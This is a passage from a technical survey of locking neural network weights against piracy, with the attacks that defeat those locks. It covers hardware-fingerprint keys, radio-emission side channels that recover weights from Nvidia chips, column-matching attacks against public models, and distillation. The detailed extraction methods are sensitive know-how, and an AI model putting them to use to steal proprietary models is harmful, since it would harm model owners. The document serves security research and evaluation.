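Here $\mathcal{L}(p_1)$ is the model's error at the permitted level of pruning and $\mathcal{L}(p_2)$ is its error at the forbidden level. The second term pushes $\mathcal{L}(p_2)$ towards $\varepsilon$, which is set to 5. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has an error of only 2.3, so the locked model learns to be confidently wrong. The same method works for number formats. The table shows results for ResNet18.

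| Permitted use | Forbidden use | Accuracy, permitted | Accuracy, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5% of weights removed | 89% | 22% |
| No pruning | 25% of weights removed | 93% | 10% |
| 32-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 90% | 25% |
| 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 90% | 28% |
| 8-bit integers | 8-bit floating point | 47% | 41% |

None of these changes noticeably reduced the accuracy of an unlocked ResNet18, so the losses come from the lock. The last row is a failure because the two formats are so similar that training couldn't separate them, and the licensed user lost half the accuracy.

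A thief can still run the model in its permitted form. In most of these tests, that form is an unpruned network in an ordinary number format, which almost any graphics card can run. If the permitted form needs special hardware, the thief can imitate that hardware in software. Clifford and colleagues found that this made a 2.7-billion-weight language model run about half as fast, which makes a pirate service more expensive to run but doesn't prevent one.

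They also tried to remove the locks by adding random noise to the weights and by retraining. The noise restored much of the accuracy in some cases and hardly any in others. Retraining a network locked against 50% pruning recovered most of its accuracy in about five passes through the data, but networks locked against 5% and 25% pruning didn't fully recover.

### Hard locks with a hardware fingerprint as the key

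A hard lock encrypts or shuffles all the weights with a key that the device computes from its own hardware. Clifford and colleagues propose three sources for the key.

The first counts how many clock cycles a graphics card needs for a long series of additions. The count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At 0.3 seconds per guess, the paper's figure for a small network, one processor core could try them all in under four days. A thief doesn't need to try them all, because cards of the same type usually give the same count, and the paper lists the counts for many of them. An H100 card also gave different counts with two versions of its software, so an update could lock out a paying customer.

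The second source is the rounding error in a series of matrix multiplications. The device turns the errors into a 256-bit string. This key is weaker than its length suggests, because cards of the same type with the same software produce the same string, and the paper lists fewer than 30 different strings for the cards it tested. A thief could also rent the right card and run the published program on it.

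Only the third source, the start-up state of the card's SRAM, provides a strong key. It supplies more than 256 unpredictable bits and can identify a single device.

A ResNet18 kept its accuracy of 95.4% with the right key and scored 10% with a wrong one. With ordinary AES encryption, a wrong key turns the weights into evenly spread random numbers, so an attacker can reject it without running the network. Clifford and colleagues therefore convert the weights to evenly spread numbers before encrypting them and reverse the conversion after decryption, so that every wrong key also gives plausible weights. This raised the time needed to test a key from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, which slows an attacker about as much as making the key two bits longer. That adds little to the security of a 256-bit key, and a 20-bit key is still too short.

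The device unlocks the weights once, when it loads the model, so the lock doesn't slow down each answer, but the plain weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised device and say that none of their methods is secure on its own.

### Reading the wires

Physical attacks on neural accelerators are well established. Isakov and colleagues described theft by memory probing and side channels in 2018. A side channel is any physical effect of a computation, such as its timing, power use or radio emissions, that reveals something about the data.

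The simplest physical attack is to record data as it passes between chips. *Hermes Attack* (2020) targets PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. The attackers worked out the format of the traffic, put the packets in order and rebuilt entire models on three Nvidia platforms. The stolen models had the same accuracy as the originals.

Encrypting the data on the wires would hide the weights, but not necessarily the network's structure. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019) reconstructs the layers from the memory addresses the device uses and from PCIe events. Knowing the structure raised the success rate of inputs designed to fool the model from at most 25.5% to 75.9%. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovers a network's structure from a graphics card's magnetic field.

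### Measuring weights from radio emissions

A chip adds up a neuron's products in several steps, keeping a running sum in a register and overwriting it each time. Each bit that flips uses a little energy and causes a faint radio signal. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovers from this signal the weights of networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for cameras, drones and robots.

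Suppose the running sum is 6, or 0110 in binary, and the next weight is 1, 2 or 3. The attacker chooses the input and calculates how many bits would flip for each possible weight.

| Candidate weight | Bits flipped, input 1 | Bits flipped, input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

Real measurements are very noisy, so the attacker records the signal for many inputs and picks the weight whose predictions best fit the recordings. The attacker can then compute the next running sum and move on to the next weight.

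Recording took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one, and lining up the signals took another day or two. After that, each weight took five or six minutes. At that rate a million weights would take about ten years on one machine, but the work is easy to divide among many machines. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and advised users to prevent physical access, but this doesn't protect the model when the pirate owns the device.

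The attack has since become faster. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix multiplication on modern Nvidia chips. These units use each weight with many inputs at once, so the researchers added up the predicted bit flips for all those inputs. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network from a few hundred thousand recordings, while the earlier attack had needed millions. Combining signals from three moments reduced the number to about 10,000 for one weight. They simplified the task by setting most of the inputs to zero.

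An antenna near an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B picked up emissions that leaked information, even from one metre away and through glass. The tests for leakage from a single weight used 300,000 recordings, so stealing a billion weights this way is far from practical. The more realistic target is the small set of additional weights that a company trains to adapt a public model, because the rest of the model is already available.

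### Which locks these attacks defeat

A thief who can read the wires leading to the accelerator can defeat any lock that decrypts the weights before sending them over those wires. For example, if a computer's main processor restores a hard-locked model and sends it to a graphics card, the thief can record every weight. Deep-Lock, which decrypts the weights at each query, avoids this if the decryption takes place inside the accelerator, because only encrypted bytes cross the wires.

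Deep-Lock's weights can still leak through radio emissions, because the correct values have to enter the multipliers. If Deep-Lock continues the AES key schedule unchanged, a thief needs only sixteen neighbouring weights to recover the master key. At five minutes per weight, the analysis would take 80 minutes once the recordings are ready.

HPNN and LLA apply the key during the arithmetic, so the wires carry the same locked weights as the file, and a thief gains nothing by recording them. The thief has to infer the key from its effects on the values inside the chip. This may be easier than measuring a weight, because an 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, while an HPNN neuron has two possible signs and a value shuffled by LLA has 16 possible positions. The thief can also calculate the values before the key acts on them, and so predict the signal that each possible sign or position would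 produce.

LLA always runs the same sequence of steps, which rules out power attacks that rely on differences between steps, but the attacks on Nvidia's chips rely on differences in the data. A wrong guess about LLA's order would imply different numbers in the multipliers and so predict a different signal. Nobody seems to have tried such an attack on LLA, and it would face a lot of noise because an accelerator processes many values at once.

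## Restoring accuracy without finding the key

A pirate can try to restore a locked model's accuracy without finding the key. In the fine-tuning attack, the pirate takes the locked weights, sets the key to any value and continues training on whatever labelled examples are available. This may produce weights that differ from the owner's but work about as well.

Alam and colleagues tried this on Deep-Lock with 10% of the training data, which is 6,000 pictures for Fashion-MNIST (clothes in ten classes) and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The Deep-Lock networks stayed at chance on both, and also on handwritten digits. In the published results they quoted for HPNN, the sign-flip lock, retraining had brought accuracy back to 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Alam and colleagues count this difference as a security advantage for Deep-Lock.

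### The fresh-training baseline

A pirate with 5,000 labelled pictures doesn't need the stolen weights at all. They can fill the same architecture with random numbers and train it from the start. The locked file is worth stealing only if it gives better results than this. If $D$ is the pirate's data, the gain is

$$G = A_{\text{locked}}(D) - A_{\text{fresh}}(D)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy after training from each starting point. A lock has protected the model's value if $G$ is close to zero or negative for the best attack anyone can find. The accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't settle this on its own.

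Alam and colleagues give no baseline for training from scratch. Experience suggests that a small image network trained from scratch on 6,000 Fashion-MNIST images usually reaches about 85% accuracy, so HPNN's 82.43% would be no gain. On CIFAR-10, accuracy from scratch depends much more on the network and the training method, so 78.53% could be a large gain or none.

Deep-Lock's result looks odd because almost any small network can learn to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy from 6,000 examples. A pirate who got 10% accuracy from the locked file would do far better by discarding its weights and training from scratch.

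HPNN's designers rightly compared fine-tuning from a random wrong key with training a new model. According to Li and colleagues, they found that fine-tuning takes more computing. Li and colleagues make the same claim for LLA but give no figures. The HPNN result is evidence that the lock works against a pirate with plenty of data, but a pirate with very little data cares more about the accuracy they can reach than about the amount of computing.

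### Why scrambled weights stall training

Random starting weights work because engineers choose their size carefully. If the weights are too large, the signal grows at every layer, and if they are too small, it shrinks toward zero.

Deep-Lock's encrypted weights are too large in magnitude, because encryption spreads them evenly over the whole range of values they can take. If that range is the whole numbers from −128 to 127 and the trained weights have a standard deviation of 10, encryption raises the standard deviation to about 74. Each layer then amplifies its signal about 7.4 times too much. The CIFAR-10 network that Alam and colleagues locked has six layers with weights, so its final scores would be about 160,000 times too large.

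The problem is far worse with 32-bit floating-point weights, because encryption also scrambles the bits that set each number's scale. Some weights end up near $10^{38}$ and others near $10^{-38}$.

Training can't easily recover from such a start. The network assigns its wrong answers a probability of essentially 1, and the first weight updates are so large that many ReLU neurons then output zero for every picture and stop learning.

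The pirate can avoid this by rescaling each layer or replacing the weights with random numbers. Accuracy should then rise to the baseline. Deep-Lock may well hide its weights, but the evidence for that has to come from its cipher and key schedule, because the flat training curve only shows that nobody rescaled the weights.

Training can also stall when every weight is visible. Suppose a lock puts the 768 columns of a weight matrix in the wrong order. Training changes weights in small steps, so to swap two columns it would have to gradually change every number in both, and most of the intermediate states are no better than the start. A program that can identify the columns can restore their order directly.

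### Matching weights to a public model

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attacks locks that, like TransLinkGuard, split the work between a graphics card and a protected area of the processor. The owners had fine-tuned the locked models from public ones. To keep the protected area's share of the work small, most of these locks only shuffle the columns of each weight matrix or multiply each column by a secret number.

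Neither operation changes a column's direction. Fine-tuning hardly changes it either, because the fine-tuned model relies on what the public model has learned. Wang and colleagues measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from the public column it came from and 0.80 from the next closest public column.

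Fine-tuning might change two public columns, (3, 4) and (4, −3), to (3.1, 4.1) and (3.9, −3.1). The lock halves the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the graphics card receives (7.8, −6.2) and (1.55, 2.05). The column (1.55, 2.05) points in almost exactly the same direction as (3, 4) and is nearly at right angles to (4, −3), so the attacker can tell that it belongs in the first position. Stretching it to the length of (3, 4) gives about (3.02, 3.99), close to the fine-tuned values of (3.1, 4.1). A little training then corrects the lengths.

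Wang and colleagues tried this on five locks with four models and seven datasets. The attacker had labels for less than 1% of the training data. The table shows some of the results for TransLinkGuard, the lock that shuffles columns. ViT classifies images, while BERT and GPT2-XL are language models. MNLI has three possible answers and SST-2 has two.

| Model and task | Retraining the locked weights | Using no weights from the device | Matching, then retraining | Retraining unprotected weights |
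|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 16.87% | 51.92% | 98.56% | 98.84% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 5.37% | 44.08% | 89.89% | 92.76% |
| BERT, MNLI | 32.74% | 56.48% | 83.58% | 83.91% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 50.92% | 66.97% | 94.95% | 94.95% |

Across all five locks, an attacker who retrained the locked weights reached on average 0.64 times the accuracy of one who used no weights from the device. Matching before retraining raised this to 1.67 times, close to the 1.70 times reached with no lock. The result from retraining alone would suggest that the locks are excellent, and designers of earlier locks had used that test as evidence of security.

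One of the five, TSQP, trains the owner's model to differ from the public one. This helped only slightly, because the owner can't change the weights much without losing accuracy. Another, SOTER, keeps a fifth of the weights in the protected area, which also helped a little but slows the device down.

The attack may also work on locks other than the five. If an HPNN owner starts from a public model, a neuron whose key bit is 1 should have weights that point almost exactly opposite to the public ones. A pirate could then recover the key by comparing the locked weights with the public ones, without an unlocked device. Nobody seems to have published this test.

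### Repairs and the attacks on them

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called ArrowCloak. Before shuffling the columns, the owner adds a different multiple of one secret column $v$ to each of them:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Here $w_i$ is the original column, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers. The exposed columns now point in almost random directions relative to the public ones. To correct the results, the protected area only has to multiply the input by $v$ once per layer. The matching attack's accuracy fell to 1.10 times that of an attacker without any weights. Models ran 2.83 times as fast as they would entirely inside the protected area, but about 46% slower than with the same division of work and unlocked weights.

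The repair lasted about a year. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, point out that every column receives a multiple of the same $v$. Suppose $v$ points along the third coordinate and turns the column (3, 4, 1) into (3, 4, 51). An attacker who ignores the third coordinate is left with 3 and 4, which still match the public column. In a real layer with 768 coordinates, giving up one direction costs almost nothing. The attack has four steps:

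1. Find the direction that the exposed columns share most strongly. The mask is so large that this is almost exactly the direction of $v$.
2. Remove that direction from both the exposed columns and the public ones.
3. Match the remaining parts one to one.
4. Estimate $p_i$ and the size of the mask for each column, subtract the mask and undo the scaling.

This takes about 12 seconds for BERT and requires no queries or training data. In six tests, it returned 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original positions. The three restored classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

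Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving equations with small random errors, which underlies much modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues show that the argument does not establish this. A security proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak as an LWE problem, which at best shows that solving LWE would be enough to break ArrowCloak.

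The owner can use more mask directions, but each adds work for the protected area. With 64 directions, the restored BERT still agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. Agreement fell to 74.43% with 256 directions and to 48.05% with 512, which is no better than guessing between two classes. Liu and colleagues calculated that correcting for 512 directions takes as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications inside the protected area, which removes the reason to use the graphics card.

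*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had meanwhile presented another attack on the older locks and proposed a mask made from a few secret directions. Xiong and colleagues report that the mask slowed models by a factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for running everything in the protected area. Some of these locks also change their secrets every few queries, so an attacker can't build up knowledge of any one set.

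Zhou and colleagues, whose matching attack on shuffled language models was described earlier, found that changing the secrets can help the attacker. The masks change but the weights underneath don't, so the attacker can separate the two by comparing several versions. Suppose each version has its own two mask directions, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, together they contain 32 + 4 = 36 independent directions. If they share only 31 originals, there are 37. The attacker can therefore put both versions in the same order by exchanging columns one at a time and counting the directions. Four aligned versions are then enough to calculate and subtract the masks, and the public model supplies the original order.

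They also show why combining the known tricks doesn't produce a new kind of lock. Any mixture of them reduces to

$$\tilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ changes a few individual weights, $L$ adds a mask with few directions, $D$ rescales the columns and $\Pi$ shuffles them. Seven published schemes fit this form, including ArrowCloak, LoRO and NNSplitter, the lock that alters a few hundred weights. The public model also helps against $S$. The attacker subtracts the public weights from the locked ones and looks for the largest differences. An NNSplitter weight that went from almost zero to 0.5 should be easy to find this way.

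*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the column mixing that Zhou and colleagues proposed. The paper describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

### Training on the device's answers

Distillation ignores the locked weights altogether. The pirate feeds inputs to a licensed device and trains a new model to give the same answers. If the device gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$ and the new model gives it $q_c$, training reduces

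$$L = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

An answer such as "70% cat, 25% dog, 5% fox" is more useful than the label "cat" because it also shows which classes the original model treats as similar.

Hiding the weights cannot stop an attacker from using a licensed device's answers, because the device has to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore treat limiting the attacker to those answers as the best a lock can do. *MirageNet* (2026) has the same aim, which makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out.

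A pirate who uses distillation instead of training anew avoids paying to label data but still has to pay for computing. Training a small image classifier may take only a few hours on one graphics card, so even a perfect lock gives the owner little protection. For a large language model, the computing can cost millions, so a lock that forces the pirate to pay for it provides most of the protection the owner wants.

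Restoring accuracy takes much less work if the lock covers only part of the model. Li and colleagues concede that with LLA, the pirate needs to replace only the locked block. The rest of the model is in the file and works. The pirate can run text through the whole model, compare its predictions with the licensed device's, and use the differences to train the new block while leaving the rest unchanged.

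By a rough estimate, training only the new block takes about 1% of the computing needed to train a new model. In one of the smaller models that Li and colleagues locked, the feed-forward part of a block has two matrices of 3,072 × 9,216 weights. Together they hold 57 million weights, about 1.4% of the model. A common rule of thumb for training language models from scratch is 20 tokens of text per weight. By that rule, the new block needs about 1.1 billion tokens, while a new 4-billion-weight model needs 80 billion. Each token takes about two thirds as much computing as in full training, because the text still has to pass through the whole model.

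Limiting what the device returns would slow this attack far more than lengthening the key would. Li and colleagues assume that the device returns scores for every token of a text. If it processes 5,000 tokens a second, it can supply scores for 1.1 billion tokens in under three days. If it returns only the text it generates, at 50 tokens a second, producing that many tokens takes more than eight months. Doubling LLA's key from 7,168 bits to 14,336 would make no difference if the locked neurons stayed in the same block, because the pirate never looks for the key.

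Query limits don't suit every product. In 28 minutes, a camera that classifies 30 pictures a second answers as many queries as CIFAR-10 has training pictures, so a strict limit would stop it from doing its job. The limit also needs a counter in secure hardware if the device works offline, and a pirate can get round it by buying more devices.

### The main schemes compared

The table below shows how the main schemes fare against the four kinds of attack. "Removal or restoration" covers attacks that bypass the lock, cut it out or undo it with the help of a public model. "Untested" means that the published work on a scheme includes no experiment on that attack, though it may offer arguments. Trying random keys, as Alam and colleagues did with Deep-Lock, doesn't count as a key search.

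Most of the "resisted" entries come from a scheme's own designers, and EdgePro's entries don't always hold for its smallest network. In the TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak tests, the distillation attacker had less than 1% of the training examples.

| Scheme | Key search | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Removal or restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN (sign flips) | Broken | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested |
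| Deep-Lock (encrypted weights) | Untested | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested |
| Filter swaps | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| NNSplitter (few altered weights) | Untested | Resisted in tests | Untested | Resisted in tests |
| AdaLoc (missing weights) | Untested | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested |
| EdgePro (neurons with set values) | Resisted in tests | Resisted in tests | Broken | Resisted in tests |
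| Pixel shuffling, 4 × 4 blocks | Resisted in tests | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested |
| Passport layers | Untested | Broken | Untested | Broken |
| Password-locked language models | Untested | Broken | Untested | Broken |
| TransLinkGuard (shuffled columns) | Broken with stored noise | Resisted in tests | Resisted in tests | Broken |
| ArrowCloak (masked columns) | Untested | Resisted in tests | Resisted in tests | Broken |
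| LLA (shuffled neurons) | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tiered Language Models | Untested | Resisted in tests | Untested | Untested |
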